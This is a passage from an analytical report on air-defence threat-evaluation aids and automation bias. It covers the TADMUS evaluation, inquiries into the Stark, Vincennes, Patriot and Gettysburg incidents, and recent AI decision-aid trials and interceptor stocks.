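To measure the harm done by wrong advice, researchers have to compare officers' performance in the cases where the aid is wrong with performance in the same cases without an aid, because an average over all cases hides the difference. If officers misjudge 10% of a set of tracks unaided and 30% when an aid gives the wrong answer, the advice has raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. Morrison and colleagues do not divide their results in this way, so the TADMUS evaluation shows that officers performed better on some measures with the aid, but not how they performed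 when the aid was wrong.

It is hard to test realistically how operators respond to an aid's wrong assessments. If the aid is right 95% of the time and each operator handles 40 tracks, each operator sees two wrong assessments, and a trial with 14 operators yields only 28. Researchers can make the aid err more often to get more data, but operators may then notice and stop trusting it. The trial would also measure bias with a less reliable aid than the one the Navy would install.

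More is known about the biases officers already have. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath that found strong evidence of several biases in naval personnel with air defence experience. One was *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. An aid can counteract this by listing the evidence against the officer's belief. But if its assessment matches the officer's first guess, the aid may just as easily strengthen the bias by seeming to provide a second opinion.

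Whether explanations help also depends on whether the advice is right. An evidence list can expose a doubtful cue, but it could also make a wrong rating more persuasive, since three correct facts in the "for" column look convincing even when they share one cause. The electrical fault in the earlier Bayesian example would produce such a list. The TADMUS researchers had good reasons to expect the list to reduce mistaken engagements, but testing this would require comparing how often officers accepted wrong assessments with and without it.

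Some experimental evidence supports displaying uncertainty. Tolcott and Marvin, whose work Hutchins and colleagues also cite, found that displays could reduce confirmation bias among US Army intelligence analysts by making the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit. Analysts have more time to locate army units than naval operators have to judge an aircraft, so the effect may differ at sea. The finding is still better evidence than people's preference for a display, because it concerns the conclusions they reached.

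### Advice for designers

Liebhaber and Feher proposed guidelines for a threat display, based on the TADMUS work, their own studies of the cues officers use, and later conversations with air defence officers. A window beside the selected track on the map would show the track's threat level, the history of that level and the evidence behind it. A separate list would rank all tracks by priority. Support for the parts of this design varies considerably, and Liebhaber and Feher acknowledge that it still needed a usability study.

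| Advice | Support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Show the threat level as a graphic or as high, medium or low | Officers' preferences and experiments on other tasks | Moderate, mostly indirect |
| Show all the evidence for and against | High ratings in the TADMUS evaluation, where it was one module of six | Moderate for usefulness, weak for preventing errors |
| List the most important cues first | Studies of how officers use cues | Moderate for convenience, unclear for accuracy |
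| Show how the threat level has changed | Officers' requests | Weak |
| Show how the track has moved | Memory errors in baseline tests, high ratings and frequent use | Fairly good |
| Keep a ranked list of tracks | Earlier recognition of critical tracks with the whole aid | Moderate |
| Let officers override the ranking | Officers' requests | Weak |

Experiments by other researchers give some support to the officers' preference for three verbal levels over a number. Kirschenbaum and Arruda found in 1994 that graphics worked better than words for tasks that require value judgements. Wallsten and colleagues found in 1993 that people understood verbal descriptions more easily than numbers. The two findings favour different formats, so together they are not evidence for combining a graphic with a word.

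A three-level display also discards information. The program based on officers' judgements rated track A at 5.2 with an airliner template and 6.7 with a military one, on a scale from 1 to 7. If a display divided that scale into three equal bands, both ratings would be "high", and the officer would not see how much the rating depended on the template. A drop from 5.1 to 4.9, which might be sensor noise, would change the label to "medium". A bar showing the range of reasonable ratings would avoid both problems without implying false precision, though it would take longer to read.

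Ordering the evidence involves a similar compromise. Placing the cues that officers value most at the top makes the list quicker to use, but Liebhaber and Feher cite experiments in which the order of information changed the judgements of both Navy and Army air defence officers. A fixed order may therefore bias every assessment in the same way. They propose bars showing each cue's effect, which would keep an influential cue visible even when it is lower in the list. This seems sensible, but it needs to be tested with the decisive evidence sometimes near the bottom.

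The history of the threat level has the least evidence to support it. Officers asked for it, but Liebhaber and Feher had not studied it. It could help an officer see that a track has grown steadily more threatening over five minutes. It could also mislead, because a rating may jump when a report arrives about something that was true all along. If intelligence staff identify track A's airport of origin after four minutes, the rating changes even though the aircraft has done nothing new. Marking the reason for each change on the history would reduce this risk.

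Displaying an aircraft's past movement has stronger support because officers misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. The prototype showed changes in altitude with a small arrow and a plot, but the evaluation did not test the plot on its own. A cheap next step would be to run the same scenarios with one module switched off at a time, which needs more teams but no new technology.

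### What a simulator leaves out

The TADMUS researchers criticised older laboratory studies of decision-making because people may think differently in contrived settings. Their own experiments used experienced officers, realistic displays and a full team, which made them far closer to the real task. But the simulator still differed from a ship in ways that affect how far the results apply.

Threats came often in the last experiment's training scenarios, which lasted about 20 minutes. The 1999 plan describes observers scoring three critical events in each. An officer in such a session knows that something dangerous will probably happen soon. In the earlier Bayesian example with linked cues, the same evidence about track A gave a 93% probability of hostility when half of such tracks were hostile, and 1% when one in a thousand was. An officer who is well calibrated for the simulator could therefore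 be much too ready to fire during a peacetime patrol, and that readiness would score well in the experiment.

The simulated aircraft also followed a script, so they did not react to what the team did, as Johnston and colleagues note. At sea, a team can test its assessment by issuing a warning, and if the pilot turns away, that is some of the best available evidence of intent. Without such reactions, officers in a simulation have less reason to use warnings to gather information, which may be another reason the aid had no measurable effect on warnings.

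The operators' lives were not at risk in these experiments. Hutchins and colleagues list fear, anxiety, fatigue and boredom among the stresses of the real task, alongside noise, vibration and extreme temperatures. Researchers can add noise and time pressure to a simulator, but they cannot make an officer believe that the ship may be hit in the next minute. Fear might lead officers to follow an aid's advice because doing so relieves them of a decision, or to ignore the screen altogether, and these experiments cannot show which is more likely.

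Long, uneventful watches are difficult to study in short experiments. In the last TADMUS experiment, each team's test runs took two hours in total. If a ship on a six-month patrol tracked 300 harmless aircraft a day, and its aid wrongly marked one in a thousand as a threat, the crew would see about 54 false warnings and quite possibly no real one. By the end, one officer may have learned to dismiss the warnings from habit, and another may have stopped looking for threats that the aid has not marked. To study this, researchers would have to follow crews for months and occasionally insert a simulated threat without notice, on displays that the crew also uses to defend the ship.

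## What investigations of mistaken shootdowns found

Inquiry reports are the best public evidence of how threat evaluation fails when the danger is real, because investigators can question the crew and compare their recollections with the sensor data, if the ship or battery recorded it. In the first case below, a crew did not engage a real attacker, while in the others, defenders shot down or damaged aircraft that were no threat to them.

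### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark as the ship patrolled the Persian Gulf, and both hit. Crane (2019), in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*, reports that the attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21.

In the timeline in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a surveillance aircraft warned the ship about the fighter at 20:00, more than an hour before the attack, and the ship's own radar picked it up at 20:58. At 21:02 the tactical action officer learned that the fighter would pass within four nautical miles (7 km), and the fighter's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked for permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer told him to wait. The fighter turned towards the ship at 21:05. The officer noticed the turn at 21:07,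 the same minute the pilot fired his first missile, which hit the ship at 21:09.

The forecast of the closest approach, like the one for track A in the earlier examples, assumed a constant course, so a single turn invalidated it.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his report with many passages blacked out. He found that the officers on watch assumed the fighter would pass harmlessly and had organised themselves to collect data for a required report on it. The weapons control console had no operator, and the technician responsible for a fire-control radar had left the room on personal business. The ship's second-in-command came in about five minutes before the attack, did not ask what was happening and saw nothing wrong. The ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

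The crew's assumption had some basis. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. A simple statistical estimate from that record would put the chance of an attack on an American warship during the next mission below about 1%. Even a 1% chance is ample reason to send a radio warning and fill an empty console. The destroyer Coontz had done much more three days earlier, when a Mirage approached but never turned towards the ship. Its crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys.

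The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp concluded the combat system could have defended the Stark if the crew had used it properly, and accused the captain of "laxness". The sensors may not have given timely warning of the missiles themselves. Neither operator of the electronic warning equipment saw an alert, and one had switched off the audible alarm because, he said, it went off too easily. But the crew had two earlier signs, the radar lock and the turn, which did not depend on detecting a missile.

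### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), is unusually informative because his team could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

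| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | New track at 900 feet, with an IFF code that any aircraft may use | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, same IFF code | A military IFF code, so an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | An F-14, to be engaged at 20 miles unless it turned away |
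| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | Still no answer to warnings; the captain held fire |
| 06:53:31 | 15 | 11,400 feet | Soon afterwards, reports that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | An attacker, descending and speeding up; the captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The airliner climbed throughout its flight and stayed inside its air corridor. The captain had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes when he fired.

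The belief that the airliner was an F-14 came mainly from one IFF reading. An operator selected its track as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track's symbol moved towards the ship, but his IFF equipment kept querying the area where he had first set it, over the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. The main system never linked a military code to the airliner, but the operator announced an F-14 on the internal voice circuit, and the identification persisted. Another officer told the captain that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

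The report of a descent is harder to explain. A petty officer who was updating the captain's team called out falling altitudes during the last half minute or so, while his own console showed the altitude rising. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's account, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they might not have reached it independently. If they did not, their agreement is weaker evidence for his account.

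Some of the memories are probably of what happened after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet and six miles away. It passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the impact, as it fell into the sea.

A mix-up of track numbers might also have contributed. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the frigate Sides reported it as 4131, and the Vincennes's crew adopted that number. About three minutes later, a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes briefly called up that track. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although it never exceeded 385. Fogarty rejected a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have checked the old number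 by mistake. However, the friendly aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so a mix-up would not explain the low altitudes that the crew remembered.

### Weak cues on the Vincennes

The crew gave several other cues too much weight. The airliner was about three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor, but the ship's large display showed the corridor as a single line, so the airliner looked off course. The captain also thought that airliners normally kept to the centre.

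The aircraft's silence was poor evidence too. The briefing for newly arrived ships had warned that on the military distress frequency, "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so silence there had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ship also sent warnings on the international distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy to monitor. The warnings gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

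Under the task force's standing instructions, ships were to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the track was labelled before any of these cues arrived. The rule made origin alone grounds for presuming hostility. In later studies of how American officers judge threat, origin was the cue they weighted most heavily. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's report before Crowe did, ordered the rule corrected.

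In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. A challenged aircraft was therefore probably military, which supports the crew's judgement that this one was. But Iran had rarely used fighters against ships since August 1986, and investigators found no record of an F-14 ever bombing a ship, so even if the aircraft had been an F-14, its intent would have been in doubt.

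### What the reviewers blamed

Fogarty found no negligence and judged that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had. He said the combat system had worked as designed, and wrote that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone. A medical team blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", its term for the unconscious distortion of evidence to fit an expected story. The officers whom Liebhaber and Feher later studied similarly fitted conflicting data into their first assumption about a track.

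Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal, and criticised the officer advising the captain for not checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the captain still faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him during a battle and had little time left. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, because the track would otherwise have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right about the label, the standing rule of assuming that unidentified tracks were hostile mattered more, because a track with no evidence of its type would have been almost as likely to be fired on as a supposed fighter.

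Crowe had a stake in the matter he was reviewing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public, incorrectly, that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal corridor.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

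Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board thought the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. It also criticised the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, which were based on weapons from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats but had little practice at spotting false alarms. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited its access to the wider air picture. The board believed that if the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

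On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after operators took the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), interference between radars had probably produced a false missile track. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. On Scharre's account, the people involved believed that they still had to decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

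The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and released a summary in 2005. It found that IFF had performed poorly, that batteries had too little information about the wider air picture, and that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system. Such automation suits a heavy missile attack, but friendly aircraft sorties in this war outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it.

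### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

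Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the carrier group with drones and cruise missiles that night, sooner than the Americans had expected. Observers on the Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. Their system had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the technical faults. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently in several ways, such as showing old information or not matching replies to tracks. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working.

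A missing reply is much weaker evidence that a track is hostile if the defender's own equipment may be faulty. In the earlier Bayesian example, silence raised the probability that a track was hostile from 2% to 16%. Suppose the ship's IFF also loses half of all valid replies (a fictional figure). Silence then raises the probability to only about 3.5%, because most friendly aircraft also appear silent. A crew that believes its equipment is working will still treat silence as strong evidence that the track is hostile.

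Poor coordination made matters worse. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain took almost five minutes after the first report of friendly fire to order any halt to the shooting.

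Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the "totality of information" available. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command, partly for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names only a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. This account seems incomplete, because a naval officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system.

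The published accounts do not include a second-by-second comparison like Fogarty's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the jets' recorded speed and altitude contradicted the cruise missile label, or whether software or a person first applied that label.

### An airliner hit by Russian air defences

Even less is public about the loss of an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet on 25 December 2024, which killed 38 of the 67 people aboard. The jet was damaged near Grozny in Russia and crashed in Kazakhstan. In a preliminary report, Kazakh investigators described damage from objects outside the aircraft. In October 2025, Russia's president said that two Russian missiles aimed at Ukrainian drones had exploded close to the jet.

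Neither account explains what the air defence crew saw. The crew may have mistaken the airliner for a drone, or fired at a real drone without knowing that an airliner was nearby. Better threat ranking would help only in the first case, which would be an error of threat evaluation. The second would be a failure to keep civilian traffic out of the line of fire.

### How the failures compare

| Case | Wrong or missing data | Sound data misread | Wrong classification trusted | Poor coordination | Too little time |
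|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Possibly no missile warning | Turn noticed late | Harmless fighter | Lookout's missile report did not reach the officer in charge | No, until the crew had wasted it |
| Vincennes | IFF reply from another aircraft | Altitude | F-14 | Sides's assessment had no effect | Yes |
| Tornado | No IFF reply | Not a main finding | Anti-radiation missile | Limited communications | Yes, about a minute |
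| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Unclear | Ballistic missile | Order misunderstood | Yes |
| Gettysburg | IFF and Link 16 faults | Unknown | Cruise missile | Little joint training, slow ceasefire | Unclear |

Every crew trusted a wrong classification before anyone ranked threats or chose weapons, and none of the published findings lists the formula for either step as a cause. A better assignment algorithm would not have saved any of these aircraft, because it would have sent the best available weapon against the wrong target. For the Stark, ranking threats would have helped only if the system had treated the approaching fighter as a possible attacker.

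The column on coordination shows how often someone nearby had judged the aircraft more accurately. On the frigate Sides, 18 miles from the Vincennes, one sailor had judged the track to be an airliner. Another officer thought it was no threat, partly because of its course and the lack of radar emissions, and turned to other things. A witness remembered people in the frigate's operations room shouting about a commercial aircraft. Sides was by then under the Vincennes's tactical command, but her crew's doubts did not stop the engagement. Sharing track numbers and positions is of limited use if ships cannot share doubts about identity as quickly.

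Crews had little time in most cases, but more time helps only if someone uses it to test the current assumption. The Stark's crew had more than an hour's notice of the fighter and seven minutes between the first radar lock and the impact.

### Automation, people or organisation

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared the Vincennes disaster would discredit the Aegis combat system, but that, according to leaked findings, its operators were at fault. The tapes partly support this, since they show that operators misreported an altitude the system had measured correctly.

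The computer held correct data, but the displays made them hard to find. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers used could not show altitude, so the officers had to read it as a number on a smaller console or listen to someone else read it, during a gun battle in which a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. The separate IFF display let an operator query one place while looking at an aircraft in another. Fogarty recommended fixing both problems, and Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Their recommendations suggest that the errors were not purely human.

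The way the crew was organised also mattered. The captain had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him and made that officer responsible for radio reports to headquarters as well. Fogarty concluded that these duties weakened the officer's ability to assess the aircraft independently. A less experienced officer took over the usual coordinating post, and in the final minute repeatedly failed to complete the button sequence needed to engage. A petty officer who had little confidence in this replacement became the dominant voice on the circuit, and he reported the descent.

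The argument that automation was the main cause is stronger for the Patriot shootdowns. Software misclassified the Tornado and, in Scharre's account of the F/A-18 case, automatic mode removed the last human decision. But people had chosen the broad classification criteria, the automatic setting and the training that encouraged trust in the system. In the Stark case, the evidence points mainly to failures of command and readiness, because the crew did little with the information it had.

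Fogarty thought that the Vincennes's captain might have held fire if he had relied more on his system, while the Gettysburg's investigators criticised reliance on the ship's technology. The two cases differed because the Vincennes's altitude data were sound and the Gettysburg's IFF was not. A crew therefore needs to know which measurements are working, and general advice to trust the system more, or less, is poor guidance. A display could help by marking a missing IFF reply as unreliable whenever the ship's own equipment has recently failed.

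Correcting for failures to fire can also encourage mistaken shootdowns. After the attack on the Stark, American commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for the Vincennes captain's decision to fire a year later. The new rules lowered the threshold for firing without improving anyone's ability to identify aircraft, though they may well have been right given the 37 deaths on the Stark.

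### Why these cases do not give an error rate

An inquiry can trace in detail how a mistake happened, but not how often such mistakes occur. The tapes from the Vincennes established that a console could display a correct altitude reading while a sailor called out the opposite. On other days, crews may have made the same mistake about aircraft that then turned away, and nobody would have examined the tapes.

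The apparent error rate also depends on what one counts. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the same two losses amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. Neither figure gives the chance that a crew will misjudge a particular track, because nobody counted how many friendly aircraft each battery considered and left alone. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries might have observed friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, so even a very rare fault could be expected to cause deaths.

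Hindsight also distorts the cases. The crews of the Coontz and the Stark each faced an Iraqi fighter within three days, but only the one that approached the Stark attacked. If its pilot had flown on without firing, the Stark's empty console and silenced alarm would probably have attracted no attention outside the ship.

Near misses could fill part of this gap. Fogarty's report mentions one from June 1988, when an American frigate challenged a British Airways flight approaching Dubai. The pilot obeyed the instruction to turn and almost collided with another civilian aircraft. The incident became known because the air traffic controllers in Dubai complained. To estimate error rates, navies would have to collect such cases routinely, along with a random sample of the tracks that crews watched but did not engage. They would then have to check the recorded data for each.

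## What trials and combat use have shown

Inquiries examine engagements that went wrong. Trials and wars could show how TEWA systems perform the rest of the time, but most public accounts come from people with a stake in the result. An official test report would be the best source because it would give the conditions, the number of runs and the errors. Most public information about recent trials comes from ministry statements, journalists' reports of briefings and manufacturers' press releases. These are fairly reliable on what took place and what the software is meant to do, but they are weak evidence of how well it works.

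### STARTLE and SYCOIEA at sea

In May 2021, the Royal Navy tested two advisory programs on the destroyer Dragon and the frigate Lancaster during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise with live missile targets off Scotland. STARTLE, made by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives operators alerts and recommendations. SYCOIEA, made by the IT company CGI, evaluates threats and proposes weapons. The official accounts do not describe either program as firing weapons.

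The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* says that the software allowed earlier detection and faster engagements, and that the ships tested it against a supersonic missile. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) goes further and claims that SYCOIEA lets a team identify missiles and choose a weapon faster than the most experienced operator could. Its support for this is one sailor's statement that he had spotted threats sooner than usual and outwitted the operations room. Neither account gives response times, the number of missiles or false alarms, or a comparison with unaided crews.

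The speed claim is plausible, since software can compare a track with stored patterns in a fraction of a second. But the sailors presumably knew that target missiles were coming. They would also have been impressed by a program that raised the alarm at every fast track, which would be dangerous near an airport. The accounts also differ on what SYCOIEA does. The government describes it as identifying the nearest threat, which is much simpler than ranking threats by danger.

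Before the exercise, Roke announced that the trial would assess the benefit of AI in a representative setting and help the company develop a deployable version. Scott's *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* also calls the trial an "operational experiment". The scientists on board may well have taken measurements that are not in the press releases.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The US Army has used its planned defence system for Guam as a step towards more automation. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), the Army intended to finish testing the system in 2026 and then add AI, starting by defining what human operators do at each terminal.

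Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a prototype for Guam that August at an Army laboratory in Texas. The company said the software monitored hundreds of tracks in a simulated setting and recommended a response to each threat, using an algorithm informed by thousands of earlier simulations. It also said the demonstration met all its criteria, but did not list them. Under the heading "Fielded in one week", it described installing the software in the laboratory. Lockheed Martin was competing for the Army's business at the time, so it had an incentive to present the results favourably. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that the prototype can exchange data with other systems, but it provides little evidence about the quality of its recommendations.

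Other American trials also focused on connecting systems. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in Las Vegas, after which an Air Force colonel said that various AI tools could work together to speed up attacks. *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (DefenseScoop, 2026) covers the first two large tests of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. The programme's deputy head said the tests were meant to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons. The director called them promising but gave few details, other than that one took place in New Mexico in June.

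Ukraine has tested an interceptor drone in combat. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that, according to defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, it destroyed a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, with 95% of the process automated. That figure is the automated share of a single engagement, not a success rate. An operator selects the target with one click, and the software then flies the drone there and guides it onto the target. The remaining 5% therefore includes deciding which track to attack and what to send against it, which is the work of a TEWA system.

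### More tracks at once

Russia launched about 27,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine over the winter, according to Ukrainian ministry figures reported by LB.ua (2026). That is about 300 a day if winter is counted as three months. A columnist quoted in NV's *Ukraine plans AI air defense to stop Russia's terror* says Russia fires up to 1,000 missiles and drones on the worst nights.

Defenders faced attacks on a similar scale during the American war with Iran in 2026. In *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*, Cooper (2026) testified that the United States and its partners had intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. Major combat lasted 38 days, so this averages about 200 interceptions a day across several countries. Cooper commanded the American forces, and his figures do not include the drones and missiles that got through.

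The Red Sea was much quieter on average, with American warships firing about 380 missiles and shells at Houthi threats in 15 months, or less than one a day. The difficulty for crews was keeping watch for long periods and then reacting within seconds, so a program that raised frequent false alarms could have done more harm than one that made small errors in ranking threats.

The fast exact assignment methods described earlier could easily handle even the largest of these attacks, and no single battery would have faced a whole night's attack on Ukraine. Identifying each track and having a suitable weapon ready are harder problems.

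### Cheap targets and costly interceptors

In January 2025, the US Navy disclosed what it had fired in the Red Sea. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 shells. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* gives prices of up to $2.5 million for an SM-2 and about $4.3 million for an SM-6, so those two types alone cost up to about $640 million. In May 2024, the Navy's surface warfare director had already put spending on munitions at a billion dollars, Janes reported.

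*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) attributes these shots to "380 separate engagements". But 220 missiles and 160 shells also add up to 380, which would mean that no ship ever fired twice at the same target. More likely, someone mistook the number of munitions for the number of engagements, so a figure for shots per engagement calculated from these numbers would be meaningless.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that the interceptors cost a hundred times more than the drones, and that the warships "lost the exchange while winning every engagement". This judgement is too harsh, because the missiles protected crews and ships worth far more than a drone.

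Scarcity is a better reason for concern than the price ratio. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated American stocks before and after the fighting with Iran. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones* gives its figures:

| Interceptor | Before the war | At the April ceasefire | 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About 2,300 | 1,030 | 759–827 |
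| THAAD | 452 | 232–262 | 234–278 |

The Patriot stock fell by 55% in less than six weeks. At that rate, the missiles left in July would have lasted about three and a half weeks, though the United States may have sent some of the missing ones to refill partners' stocks. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, expects that shortages may force defenders to take more risks, which could mean firing fewer interceptors at each target or letting some targets through. Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, told senators that using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper threats was "economically untenable" in the long term. He was asking for money to develop alternatives, but the stock figures support his claim.

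The main remedy so far has been cheaper weapons. Task & Purpose reports that by mid-2024 the US Navy was using less expensive Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles against Houthi drones. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports that the country produced 100,000 interceptor drones in a year because it could not shoot down hundreds of drones a day with expensive missiles.

Assignment software can choose a cheap interceptor only if the defender has already bought some. The software becomes more useful once the defender has several kinds of interceptor, because greedy search is then no longer reliable. A commander could still get much of the benefit from a simple rule, such as saving Patriots for the missiles that nothing else can stop.

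### Friendly and civilian aircraft

During an Iranian attack on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect a Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, the error may have been the pilot's and may not have involved ground-based threat evaluation software.

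Gopalaswamy and Dant describe the opposite error. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired at it, and it killed three soldiers. A rule that made crews quicker to fire might have saved the soldiers, but it might also have made incidents like the one in Kuwait more likely.

The mix of friendly and hostile aircraft has also changed. Cooper reported more than 10,200 American sorties and 1,500 intercepted ballistic missiles in 2026. That is about 7 sorties per missile, compared with more than 4,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, and counting drones, which outnumbered the missiles, would lower the 2026 ratio further. These totals do not give the odds for any one battery, because many of the sorties were over Iran and partner countries flew their own. Still, a prior probability that a track is hostile, if taken from 2003,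 would have been far too low for the Gulf in 2026.

Attacks also disrupt civilian air traffic. JNS's *US forces down Iranian missiles and drones across Gulf region* reports that drones struck the passenger terminal at Kuwait's international airport and that flights were suspended or diverted. A diverted airliner may leave its usual air lane and descend towards an unexpected airport. These are two of the cues that made track A look suspicious in the earlier examples, and they would become common among harmless aircraft just when crews were most worried about an attack. A TEWA system that did not receive the diversion orders would give those cues too much weight.

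As part of the response, teams of American soldiers have worked inside partner countries' Patriot units, partly to coordinate who fires at what, according to Cooper.

### Programmes in late 2026

The command software is central to Golden Dome. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* reports that General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, calls it a "glue layer" between existing command systems. In January 2026 he planned to have a first version that summer, connect interceptors in 2027 and demonstrate an initial defence in 2028. By August, the group of companies building the software had grown from six to nine, but its funding for the following year was still uncertain.

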